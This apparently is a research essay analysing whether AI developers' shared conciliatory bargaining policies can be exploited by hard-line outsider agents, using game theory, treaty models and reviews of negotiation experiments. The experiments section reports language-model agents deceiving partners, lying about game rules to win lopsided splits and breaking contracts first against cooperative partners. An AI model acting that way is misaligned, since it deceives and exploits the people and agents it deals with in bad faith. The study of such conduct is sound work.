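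Future systems may have better ways to bind themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI could deploy subagents that must follow auditable instructions. DiGiovanni mentions interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings and might let others verify a commitment. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, note that verification could help agents make cooperative commitments, but could also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

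A commitment can be worth much less if it might not hold. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies players who try to commit to a proposal before negotiations but may later find they are free to compromise. As both players' commitment power approaches zero, every equilibrium outcome approaches a generalised Nash bargaining solution, which maximises a weighted product of the two players' gains. With equal weights, that would give each side 50 of the 100 units.

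However, Tatur's players take their doubts about each other into account, and an agent that follows a simple concession rule might not. If the rule is to give way whenever the other side appears immovable, a bluff could be enough to win a concession. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate. A developer could avoid this by sending a simple program that repeats the same number. The outsider's chances therefore depend partly on how much proof signatories require before they concede.

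### Treating outsiders like signatories

The running example applies one rule to every partner, but signatories could write a rule that varies by partner. DiGiovanni gives several examples of information a program might use, including whether the other program is unconditionally committed to certain demands. An agent with this information could concede only to partners that pass some test, and the outsider's demand for 80 would then earn nothing.

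Signatories may still have reasons to treat outsiders and each other alike. A failed negotiation with an outsider can be just as destructive as one with another signatory. Signatories also rarely need the concession with each other, since their agents already ask for 50 each. The concession is mainly meant to avoid conflict with agents that follow other rules, so excluding those agents would remove much of its benefit.

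It may also be hard to tell who is an outsider. Suppose a company uses a model from a developer that joined the agreement, but instructs it to hold out for 80. The agent then behaves exactly like the outsider's, and checking who developed its model would not reveal this. Checking how the agent bargains might.

Of the five premises, this is probably the easiest for signatories to make false by changing the agreement. They can do so before any outsider acts, but they must then accept some conflicts that the original policy would have avoided.

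### Keeping the policy after losing by it

Once the outsider has bound its agent, a signatory's agent does better by taking 20 units than by refusing. A signatory that considers each encounter separately will therefore never find a reason to stop conceding. It will see the problem only when it adds up its results, which after 100 encounters are 3,000 units lower than equal splits would have given it.

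A party that expects many negotiations can cite the others as a reason to stand firm in any one of them. Schelling described how a union with several employers can argue that a concession to one would weaken its position with the rest. Nobody would believe this argument from signatories while their published policy commits them to making concessions to every stubborn partner.

If the signatories do lower their limit, the outsider's commitment hurts the outsider. Suppose the new limit is 50. The agent that demands 80 now gets nothing, although a more moderate agent would get 50. Sixty failed negotiations would cancel the extra gains from 100 successful ones. An outsider that expects a quick revision might keep the ability to change its agent's demand, but this would make the demand less credible.

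A revision could be slow if every signatory must consent to it, or if old versions of their agents remain in use. Signatories might also leave the agreement before it is revised. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, and its analysis applies here too. Two of the factors are limited losses when others do not reciprocate and limited gains from failing to reciprocate. Both are weak in the running example, since a signatory loses 30 units to an outsider and the outsider gains 30.

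This premise is plausible over a few months but doubtful over several years. The outsider may not need years, though, because in a single dispute over something very large, it could collect its gain before the signatories can learn from the loss.

### When the gain exceeds the costs

An outsider that demands 80 units instead of an equal split gets 30 more if its partner accepts and 50 less if its partner refuses. Suppose that all of its partners would accept an equal split, but a share *r* of them refuse the higher demand. The outsider then averages 80 × (1 − *r*) units, which is more than the 50 it would get from equal splits only if *r* is below 37.5%. If the outsider also lost 10 units to a reprisal after every demand for 80, the strategy would fail once more than 25% refused.

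There is some evidence that aggressive bargaining can be profitable despite many refusals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people, several leading language models and customised Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs statistically as they play. The Bayesian agents gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models tended to make more conservative trades. But these were dynamic games with several players, where a player might still trade after a proposal was rejected. In the running example, one refusal leaves the outsider with nothing from that encounter.

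The example also assumes that the signatory has no one else to deal with. If it could get 50 by dealing with another signatory, it would have no reason to accept 20, and the hard-line outsider would lose the trade. An outsider should therefore find it difficult to exploit signatories in an open market with many potential partners. It has better prospects where neither side can switch partners, as in several of DiGiovanni's examples, such as legal settlements and disputes over what a jointly trained successor system should be designed to do.

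### Two agents that both lock in a demand

A hard-line agent can also do badly against other hard-line agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they find out. Both then get nothing, when either would have done better by giving way and taking 40%.

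Schelling described the same problem with letters. If an offer binds its author once signed, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives, two people can sign incompatible offers before either letter is delivered. Faster communication shortens the delay but doesn't remove the temptation to commit first. An agent that waits to see the other side's commitment avoids making an incompatible one, but may have to accept whatever terms that commitment leaves.

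For a similar reason, greater openness can reduce accidental clashes while increasing the reward for committing first. Clifton notes that a country watching another closely may detect preparations for a dangerous commitment in time. But a driver in the game of Chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver cannot see this.

DiGiovanni doubts that more capable agents could always predict each other well enough to avoid the problem. An agent's past decisions may come from situations with much lower stakes, and its beliefs may have changed since. Agents that reason in very similar ways might predict each other accurately, but he expects several groups of such agents to exist, and agents in different groups to predict each other much less accurately. Macé and colleagues add that even arbitrarily capable agents may handle limits on computation differently, and so make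 incompatible demands.

These clashes limit what an outsider can gain from the signatories' policy. An agent bound to demand 80 succeeds against signatories but gets nothing when it meets another outsider's agent bound to the same demand. Two copies of the searching program described earlier would settle at 50 each. But a searching program that met an agent bound to demand 80 would still insist on 50, and both would get nothing. As more outsiders adopt hard-line agents, those agents meet each other more often and their average gain falls. The signatories' policy would then prevent conflict in their own negotiations while encouraging it among outsiders.

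## Who joins the agreement and who stays out

An outside developer whose agent demands 80 of the 100 units does well while no one else does this. But other developers can copy the strategy, and signatories can leave the agreement to use it too. Two agents that each demand 80 units can't both get them, so the advantage disappears once enough agents make this demand.

### Where the mix settles

Suppose agents from many developers meet at random. A share *h* of them are hard-line agents that demand 80, and the rest follow the conciliatory policy with a limit of 80. Two hard-line agents get nothing from each other, so on average:

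- a conciliatory agent earns 50(1 − *h*) + 20*h*;
- a hard-line agent earns 80(1 − *h*).

Hard-line agents earn more when their share of the population, *h*, is below 0.6, and conciliatory agents earn more when it is above 0.6. If developers copy whatever earns more, the population settles at 60% hard-line agents. Both types then average 32 units, because 36% of encounters end in disagreement. If nobody made hard demands, everyone would get 50 units.

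This reasoning comes from biology. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used it to explain why animals of the same species usually fight without serious injury. They argued that such restraint benefits the individual animal as well as the species.

If hard-line agents demand exactly the acceptance limit, *L*, their share settles at (*L* − 50)/50. Raising the limit from 60 to 90 therefore increases the hard-line share from 20% to 80% and reduces the average payoff from 48 units to 18.

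### When disagreement costs more

So far, both sides have received nothing when they disagree. Suppose instead that each side loses 40 units, perhaps because the agents damage each other's property. A hard-line agent now averages 80(1 − *h*) − 40*h*. The conciliatory agent's average stays the same, because it always settles. When a third of agents are hard-line, both kinds of agent average 40 units.

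| Cost of disagreement to each side | Hard-line share | Encounters that fail | Joint loss in each failure | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 100 | 32 |
| 40 | 33% | 11% | 180 | 40 |
| 250 | 10% | 1% | 600 | 47 |

Making conflict more damaging deters hard-liners here because only they suffer the damage. Each failed negotiation destroys more value, since both sides lose the 100 units they could have divided and suffer the added damage. But failures become so much rarer that the average outcome improves.

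That conclusion depends on several assumptions that may not hold. It assumes developers have time to adjust. If the damage rises to 40 while 60% of agents are still hard-line, the average drops from 32 to 17.6. It also assumes developers suffer the damage themselves. If the damage falls on bystanders, it deters nobody, and 36% of encounters still cause it. And an average over many encounters matters little if a single failure could be a war that prevents any later encounters.

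### Agents that insist on half

Some agents might ask for 50 and refuse anything less. If these firm agents make up more than 37.5% of an otherwise conciliatory population, hard demands are no longer advantageous, for the reason given in the previous section.

Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studied a similar mix of obstinate agents, whose demands never vary, and sophisticated agents, which adapt to the other side. When the amount to divide is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. In sufficiently noisy conditions, sophisticated agents survive alongside greedy ones, and some encounters end in conflict because "flexibility attracts greediness" (Ellingsen 1995, an earlier version of the paper). Noise presumably hurts obstinate agents because two that each insist on 50 units will clash if there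 turn out to be only 80.

Firm agents protect everyone else, but nothing stops their numbers from falling. When there are no hard-line agents, firm and conciliatory agents both get 50 from everyone they meet, so a population can drift towards conciliation without any agent doing worse. In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) simulated what happens after such a drift, using 100 agents that bargained in random pairs, copied the strategies of successful agents from time to time, and occasionally picked a strategy at random.

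When every agent had to hold to a fixed demand, nearly all soon settled on demanding half. Dawid and Dermietzel then added a responsive strategy, which takes whatever the other side leaves. In a typical run, equal division prevailed until about round 23,000, by which time many agents had become responsive. A few agents that demanded everything then appeared by chance. They did very well and spread until no responsive agents were left and almost every encounter failed. Equal division took nearly 10,000 rounds to recover. A responsive agent in effect has an acceptance limit of 100, for which the formula above gives a hard-line share of 100%.

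Agents that could observe more of the population recovered faster. In one version of the simulation, agents averaged 29.7 units per 100 when each compared five others before choosing a strategy, and 46 when each could compare all 100. Unlike these agents, developers can study a published policy, so they would probably find its weakness much sooner than they would by chance. They might also learn from a breakdown sooner. The simulation therefore shows how a collapse could happen, but its timing has little bearing on AI developers.

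### Whether the agreement enforces itself

Torges expects agreements on compatible features to be largely self-enforcing. He reasons that the developers are playing a coordination game, like the choice of concert, in which a developer that departs from the agreed outcome harms itself as well as its partner. Free-riding is therefore impossible, and developers need little monitoring.

He is right as long as departing from the agreed policy causes bargaining to fail. A signatory that switches to demanding 80 loses 50 units in each encounter if the others insist on 50, but gains 30 if they accept demands of up to 80. Under both agreements, all the agents settle at 50 while everyone complies, but only the agreement to insist on 50 deters a signatory from demanding more.

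Even under that agreement, a signatory goes unpunished if it quietly raises its acceptance limit to 80. It still gets 50 from every other signatory, and it avoids failed deals with outsiders. If more than 62.5% of agents do this, hard demands become profitable again. An agreement that relies on firmness may therefore need some monitoring after all, to catch members that soften.

In a footnote, Torges qualifies his claim for different reasons. A developer might sign the agreement and then back out when it has to implement it, because people often give immediate burdens far more weight than they had planned to. The theory also treats each developer as a single actor with unchanging preferences, but new leadership might value the agreement differently. Either could lead a developer to abandon an agreement that still serves its interests. A conciliatory policy has a more basic weakness, because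 even a patient developer with stable leadership gains by leaving.

A developer can exploit the policy by breaking its terms after signing or by never signing. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, separates these problems for treaties between states and finds that, for an important class of treaties, a threat strong enough to stop countries from withdrawing will also stop them from cheating, because a cheat can do no more harm than a country that has left. Similarly, in the running example, a signatory that secretly deploys a hard-line agent gets 80 from the others, the same as one that leaves openly.

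As Barrett points out, firms, unlike states, can write their cooperation into a contract that courts will enforce, provided the cooperation is legal. Such a contract could stop a signatory from deploying a hard-line agent while it is in force, but it cannot bind a developer that never signed.

### The tests for leaving and joining

McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) note in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* that theorists typically use the idea of a self-enforcing agreement to predict how many parties an environmental treaty will have. The usual method comes from research on cartels, groups of firms that jointly keep prices high.

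*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a cartel that sets the price while all other firms sell as much as they like at that price. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Both comparisons include the price change that the move would cause. Outsiders always earn more than members, because members hold back output to support the price. A member may still stay, because leaving would lower the price it receives. The paper proves that some cartel size always passes both tests if the number of firms is finite. In its worked example, that size is three firms in any industry with at least four.

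Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that treaties that no third party can enforce achieve little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a study for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example with ten identical countries that can each reduce pollution. When three sign, each signatory has a net benefit of 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. An outsider that joined them would get only 5,600, so no other country signs. The treaty raises total benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would bring 200,000.

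We can apply the same tests to bargaining policies. Suppose there are ten developers of equal size, and each one's agents meet the other nine developers' agents equally often. Signatories follow the conciliatory policy with a limit of 80, and outsiders demand 80.

| Number of signatories | Average for a signatory | Average for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
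| 9 | 46.7 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 50.0 | – |

Full membership fails the internal test because the first developer to leave would raise its average from 50 to 80. Only an agreement with four signatories passes both tests. If one of the four left, it would gain 30 units from each of the three others but lose 20 against each of the six outsiders. Its average would fall from 30 to 26.7, so the signatories stay mainly because so many hard-line agents are outside. An outsider that joined would see its average fall from 35.6 to 33.3.

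If the signatories insist on 50 instead, all ten developers can belong to the agreement. A developer that left to demand 80 would get nothing rather than 50, so it would gain by rejoining.

In the treaty example, when a country leaves, the remaining signatories reduce their own efforts, which hurts the country that left. Barrett concludes in the FAO study that this penalty is too weak to hold a large group together. Signatories with a fixed conciliatory policy impose no penalty at all, since they go on conceding to a developer that has left. In later work, Barrett contrasts the Kyoto climate treaty, which had nothing to deter countries from staying out, with the Montreal ozone treaty, which restricts trade with non-members.

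The tests also don't determine which four developers join. Each of the ten would rather be one of the six outsiders, so all may wait for others to sign. d'Aspremont and colleagues quote the economist George Stigler's remark that the promoter of a merger receives from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

Proposals for treaties on AI development have a similar weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists countries outside the agreement among the threats to it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of such agreements by how much defecting first would improve a state's chance of winning the AI race. By a similar measure, a bargaining policy with a limit of 60 is much safer than one with a limit of 80, because the first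 developer to leave gains 10 units in each encounter instead of 30.

Developers could also make the policy take effect only if every major developer signs, and lapse if one leaves. A developer that left would then have nobody to exploit. But each major developer could then block the agreement and demand favours for its signature. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns of similar leverage in a different kind of clause. If a treaty could end only once a particular state had joined a global AI project, that state would have considerable influence over how long the treaty lasted.

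### Where AI developers differ from cartels and treaties

Only a few developers are likely to matter. That would help a cartel, because one firm's departure moves the price more when there are few firms. It doesn't help a conciliatory agreement in this way, since even with only two developers, either can go from 50 to 80 by leaving while the other keeps conceding. Barrett also finds that how many parties count as a small number depends on the problem. Three countries can be too many for full cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others, though cooperation among that many lasts only when there is little to gain from it.

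Breaches of an agreement are easier to trace when it has few parties. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, a 2026 proposal for deals between AI laboratories, makes this point but adds that the laboratories would still have to pay to arrange and verify each deal.

Developers also differ in size, whereas the cartel and treaty models assume identical members. Suppose every developer has signed, and one whose agents make up 40% of the market leaves to demand 80 from everyone else. Its agents still divide equally with each other, so its average rises from 50 to 68, while the remaining signatories' average falls to 38. If a developer with 5% of the market leaves instead, its average rises to 78.5 and the signatories' falls only to 48.5. The small developer gains more per encounter and does so little damage that the signatories might not bother to change their policy.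 But if eight developers of that size left, the signatories' average would fall to 38, the same as when the large one leaves.

Differences among potential members can also make it easier to predict who will join. Barrett's FAO study suggests that countries with more to gain from a treaty are its natural signatories, although more than one set of members may then be stable. Among AI developers, the largest might be the most likely founders, since they gain the least per encounter by leaving and their departure is the most likely to provoke a change of policy.

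d'Aspremont and colleagues describe their model as static, but developers release new systems repeatedly. A developer could leave the agreement for one release, collect 80 until the signatories lower their limit, and then go back to asking for 50, losing nothing if it can update its agent in time.

Repeated releases also weaken the agreement to insist on 50 because, as Torges notes, a developer may hold out for a while in the hope that the others will give in. Suppose one developer demands 80 and gets nothing for three releases, and then the others give in. If each release brings the same number of encounters, five releases at 80 would make up for the three it lost. Holding out benefits the developer only if the others give in, and they have just as much reason to wait for it to lower its demand.

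## Experiments with hard-line and accommodating agents

An outsider whose agent demands 80 of 100 units gets more than it would from equal splits only if fewer than 37.5% of its partners refuse. Experiments can measure how often agents refuse, and several have paired tough negotiators with accommodating ones, mostly with language models on both sides. The results suggest that current models concede when pressed. But none of these experiments includes an outsider who learns of a publicly agreed policy and builds an agent to exploit it, so they test only parts of the argument.

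### Asking for more in a game of alliances

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted the board game Risk for four players, each trying to conquer two secretly assigned regions of a small map. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with an opponent and agree on a truce, a joint attack or a gift of troops. Nothing enforces these deals. The players were agents running on six models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

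The researchers played 162 starting positions with ordinary agents, then replayed them with one player instructed to propose deals that favoured its own position, even if the others might refuse. That player's win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%, or from about 36 games to 50 (p = 0.024, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the instruction made no difference). Refusals did not become more common, as 95.1% of negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 93.9% before. But the share of deals that went through without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5%.

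The refusal rate of about 5% isn't really comparable to the 37.5% at which demanding 80 units stops being worthwhile, because the aggressive agent could lower its demand after an ambitious opening and a hard-line agent could not.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from better terms:

| | Ordinary agents | Aggressive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.29 | 0.44 |
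| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Negotiations involving deception | 21.1% | 30.3% |
| Agreements kept | 70.6% | 63.9% |

The aggressive agent received more promises but also made more, so the balance hardly changed. It also deceived its partners more often and kept fewer agreements. A separate instruction to use deception when necessary raised the win rate to 32.7%. Some of the benefit of bargaining aggressively may therefore have come from bad faith, which helps in a game where promises aren't binding.

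The statistical evidence is also modest. O'Neill and colleagues tested five changes to the agents' behaviour, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.01. None of the three instructions that raised the win rate meets that standard.

The best player in the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not bargain especially hard either. With no special instruction, it won 44.6% of games on a subset of 82 starting positions, compared with 22.0% for the ordinary agents. Yet 79.8% of its deals went through without a counteroffer, and it promised troops about twice as often as it received such promises. Its skill at the rest of the game evidently made up for its generous deals.

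The extra instruction contained nothing about how the opponents negotiated. The aggressive agent could learn this only from the conversations and moves it saw during a game.

### Warm, dominant and greedy agents

A much larger competition produced a partly contrary result. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well behind the frontier. Every agent negotiated with every other, in a total of about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. In the chair sale, one side's gain is the other's loss, but in the other two scenarios both sides can gain by conceding on the issues they care less about.

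Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached more deals in both kinds of negotiation but claimed less of the value when they reached one, while dominant agents claimed more. In the tenancy and job negotiations, warm agents still earned more overall because they made more deals.

Invented figures for the 100-unit game illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a warm agent settles 95% of the time and gets 48 units per deal, so it averages 45.6 units per negotiation. A dominant agent that gets 60 units per deal but settles only 70% of the time averages 42. If its partners became more willing to settle and it reached a deal 90% of the time, it would average 54 and overtake the warm agent. A conciliatory agreement would supply such partners. The warm agents' success in the competition should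 therefore give signatories little reassurance, because it depended on opponents sometimes walking away from dominant agents.

Warmth also differs from conciliation, since a friendly agent can still refuse anything below 50. And because people chose how to write their instructions, those who wrote warm ones may have written better ones in other respects. Participants practised by running their own drafts against each other, so they could tune an agent to a general style of opponent, but not to a rule they knew the opponent would follow.

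Greed has been easier to isolate because researchers can instruct one agent to be greedy and leave the rest alone. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which six parties negotiate over a construction project. Each party has a private score for every possible deal and a minimum score it should accept. A lead party makes the final proposal, which succeeds if at least five parties, including two with vetoes, reach their minimums. The table gives the share of games that succeeded. The GPT-4 results come from the original experiment.

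| Greedy parties | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 85% | 81% |
| One party other than the lead | 80% | 95% | 57% |
| The lead party | 45% | 50% | 27% |
| All six | 50% | 15% | 26% |

A party scored higher when it was greedy than when it was cooperative. With the two models in the replication, more games also succeeded when one party other than the lead was greedy. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have responded by conceding earlier or forming broader coalitions. But they ran each variant only 20 times, so the rise in the success rate from 55% to 80% amounts to five games, and with GPT-4 the rate fell.

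The drop when all the agents were greedy is more convincing, at least for Qwen2.5-72B, which went from 17 successful games to 3. It fits the earlier argument that hard demands work while they are rare but ruin negotiations once they are common. The greedy agents had instructions to maximise their own scores and did not know the other parties' scores or minimums.

### When a refused offer costs little

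*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* describes a game in which three players started with coloured chips that they valued differently and took turns proposing exchanges. A player whose offer was refused lost only one of its three turns. Aggressive statistical agents gained the most, achieving 74–80% of the largest possible total gain, compared with 54–69% for people and GPT-4o and 42–45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

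Each group contained only one kind of player, so the statistical agents made their gains by trading with one another, not with softer bargainers. GPT-4o sometimes offered as many as five chips for each one it requested, so an aggressive partner would probably have done well against it, but the experiment did not test that pairing.

The statistical agents also took a hard line only when they made offers. When they received one, they accepted any trade that left them better off, however lopsided. In the terms of the 100-unit game, they combined high demands with an acceptance limit close to 100. Each agent correctly assumed in its calculations that the others would accept on this basis, so it did know its opponents' rule, though not how much they valued each chip. The agents used the rule much as an outsider would, weighing the gain from a bolder offer against the chance of refusal. But all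 three players followed the same rule and took turns proposing, so none had a lasting advantage.

Designers of negotiation software have pitted their programs against each other in an annual competition since 2010. The contests are mostly one-on-one, and success in them may reveal little about bargaining in general. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simple program called MiCRO, which does not try to model or learn about its opponent, beat the strongest entrants from four years of the competition. It won by exploiting regularities in the negotiation problems.

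De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran a tournament that was more like a market. Nine types of software negotiated freight prices, as shippers and as carriers. Each shipper negotiated with several carriers at once. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, and shippers preferred the cheapest carrier they had a deal with. A carrier could therefore negotiate a good price for itself and still lose the business to a rival.

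One program had learned to negotiate in isolated pairs. As a carrier, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce instead, it won business in 16% of its negotiations, down from 62%. This fits the earlier point that an outsider is likely to do poorly where signatories can turn to someone else. The evidence is indirect because the program had learned to do well in single negotiations and was not bound to make a high demand.

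The tournament also included nine language models, which had up to 72 billion parameters and were much smaller than the leading commercial systems. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, the language models lost 32 by a statistically significant margin and won none. An outsider might therefore do better with specialised software than with a language model, and a fixed program would also make a hard demand more believable.

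### Training an agent against a fixed opponent

An outsider could also let its agent practise against the signatories' agents until it finds what works. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. In its main game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, a private draw of rock, paper or scissors determines which player values a coin at 10 points and which values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten between them, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

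If both players are honest and let whoever values the coins more take all ten, each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points. Piche and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the two players' combined points and others to maximise only their own. When a selfish agent played a cooperative one, the selfish agent averaged 50.6 points and the cooperative agent 17.5.

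Cooperative agents earned about 32 points less per round against selfish agents than against each other, but the selfish agents earned less than 1 point more than two cooperators would each have earned. Most of the loss was waste, because coins went to players who hardly valued them. A developer that could count on cooperation would therefore have little reason to build a selfish agent for this game. The incentive was stronger in a second game, in which players divided several kinds of items and knew each other's values. An agent that always asked for everything averaged 141.7 against one that always cooperated, whereas two cooperators could have earned about 128 each. In the 100-unit game, a successful demand for 80 wastes nothing, so the outsider gains everything that the signatory loses.

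Piche and colleagues then trained a small model against a much larger one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which ran on its low reasoning setting and did not learn. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their scores widened. Weis and colleagues obtained a similar result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agents in Piche and colleagues' experiment could talk. The small model sometimes lied about the rules, such as by claiming that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the unequal division that followed. A single training run against GPT-5 nano produced a similar pattern.

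The small model found its opponent's weaknesses through play, without being given a description of the opponent's policy. This supports the earlier suggestion that an outsider can learn an acceptance limit by experiment even if the signatories never publish it. But the opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, was not following a policy of conceding to avoid disagreement. It was weak partly because it accepted false statements as true, and better reasoning might fix this without making it concede less readily.

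Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment to produce agents that cooperate with cooperative partners and stop when a partner takes advantage of them. The new model, trained the same way as before but against these agents, could not exploit them and learned to cooperate instead. Against selfish agents that had finished training, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 26.2 points to the selfish agents' 30.0, a much smaller gap than the unconditional cooperators suffered. However, two of eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy behaviour, and an attempt with a different model family failed.

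Developers may also produce hard-line agents without intending to. When Piche and colleagues trained models from several families to maximise their own rewards against copies of themselves, the models became greedy in every game. An outsider that trains its agent only for profit could therefore make it demand too much, even without knowing about the signatories' agreement.

### Taking advantage after a deal

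A developer's agent can also gain at a cooperative partner's expense by agreeing to reasonable terms and then breaking them. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, studied this with Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In their simulation, a caterer and a customer carry out a contract over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. The researchers supplied 180 ready-made contracts and paired each model with simple programs. One program kept to the contract unless its partner broke it first, and another never delivered or paid anything.

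All three models broke contracts with the cooperative program, in 16% to 90% of games depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. The caterer then had nothing left to withhold, so its readiness to stop cooperating didn't protect it. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 366.1 as the customer, compared with 343.8 for the cooperative program in the same role.

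As caterers, the models had mixed success:

| Caterer | Average profit | Games in which it broke the contract first |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative program | 49.0 | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.7 | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9 | 41.7% |

Two of the models earned more than the cooperative program. Gemini 3.6 Flash earned less than the program, even though it broke contracts more often.

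The models were much less accommodating when their partner cheated. Once the other side had broken the contract, the models broke it too in 89.5% to 100% of games, but they differed in how quickly they reacted. As the caterer, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 to the program that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

This seems at odds with the board game, where agents kept making deals with an aggressive partner. A likely reason is that missing a payment clearly breaches a written contract, whereas demanding favourable terms breaks no agreement and can look like ordinary bargaining. An outsider that demands 80 units breaks no agreement either, so signatories can't assume that a model which protects itself from cheating will also resist a hard demand.

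The models' default instruction was to maximise their own utility, and they could see and respond to what their partner paid or delivered. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to break the contract first, or told the models that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of first breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the models earned less. How much an agent takes advantage of others thus depends heavily on its developer's instructions, and an outsider can give quite different instructions from signatories.

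An agent that takes too much can also destroy what it hopes to gain from. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), four agents shared a resource such as a fishery. Four cooperative agents running on GPT-4.1-mini made it last all 12 rounds and collected 120 units each. With one uncooperative agent in the group, the resource ran out after about five rounds on average, and agents collected an average of only 47.7 units each. That average includes the uncooperative agent, so it doesn't show whether that agent came out ahead.

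### Telling an outsider about the policy

These experiments support some premises of the exploitation argument better than others. Language models often settle with partners that ask for more, and an agent can learn a fixed opponent's weaknesses through practice. The experiments provide much less evidence about credible commitment, because most of the aggressive agents could lower their demands. They also don't show what signatories would do after months of losses, because they didn't include a group of developers who could revise the policy.

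None of the studies measures how an outsider's behaviour changes when it is given a publicly agreed policy. The aggressive agents in the board game had only a general instruction. The model trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned its opponent's behaviour on its own. The statistical traders knew the rule their opponents used, but followed the same rule.

Researchers could test this directly with the 100-unit game. They could instruct one group of agents to accept demands of up to 80 and another to accept no more than 50. Some outsiders would read the agents' policy before playing, and others would receive no information about the agents. If publication makes exploitation worse, outsiders that read about the limit of 80 should demand more, and earn more, than those that read nothing. Reading about the limit of 50 should not raise outsiders' demands.

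Knowing the limit could gain an outsider much more. In the earlier example, an outsider that thought the limit was equally likely to be 60, 70, 80 or 90 did best by demanding 60. If it knew the limit was 80, it could demand 80 and gain 20 more units from each signatory.

Such a test should include some outsiders that can lower their demands and some that cannot, to separate the effect of information from that of commitment. It should also check whether the signatories' agents obey their own limits. A language model instructed to refuse demands above 80 might accept 85 from a persistent partner, and the published policy would then understate how much an outsider could take. Or it might refuse 75 because the demand seems unfair, and an outsider that relied on the published limit would get nothing.

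## Conciliation reserved for agents that reciprocate

The third premise of the exploitation argument is that signatories treat outsiders as they treat each other. This premise is false under conditional cooperation, because signatories offer conciliation only to agents that meet a stated test, such as following a reciprocal policy.

In the 100-unit game, an agent could count as reciprocal if it follows an impartial standard, meaning a rule that would give the other side the same share if their positions were reversed. An agent that always divides by contribution passes this test, and one that demands 80 in every position fails. Suppose signatories' agents accept demands of up to 80 from agents that pass and up to 50 from all others. They can still settle honest disagreements with reciprocal partners, but a hard-line agent that demands 80 gets nothing.

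### What refusal costs

A signatory that refuses an agent locked into demanding 80 gives up the 20 units it could have had by conceding. The policy benefits the signatory only if it changes what developers build. If an outside developer replaces its hard-line agent with one that asks for 50, the developer gets 50 units per encounter instead of nothing, and the signatory gets 50 instead of the 20 from conceding.

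Compared with conceding, the signatory loses 20 units per encounter until outsiders adapt and gains 30 per encounter afterwards. If outsiders take a year to replace their agents, the signatory breaks even eight months later, assuming a steady rate of encounters. If some outsiders never adapt, the policy is still worthwhile as long as more than 40% do. But in a single large dispute with an agent that is already locked in, there are no later encounters to make up the loss. Signatories therefore have good reason to announce the policy before outsiders build their agents.

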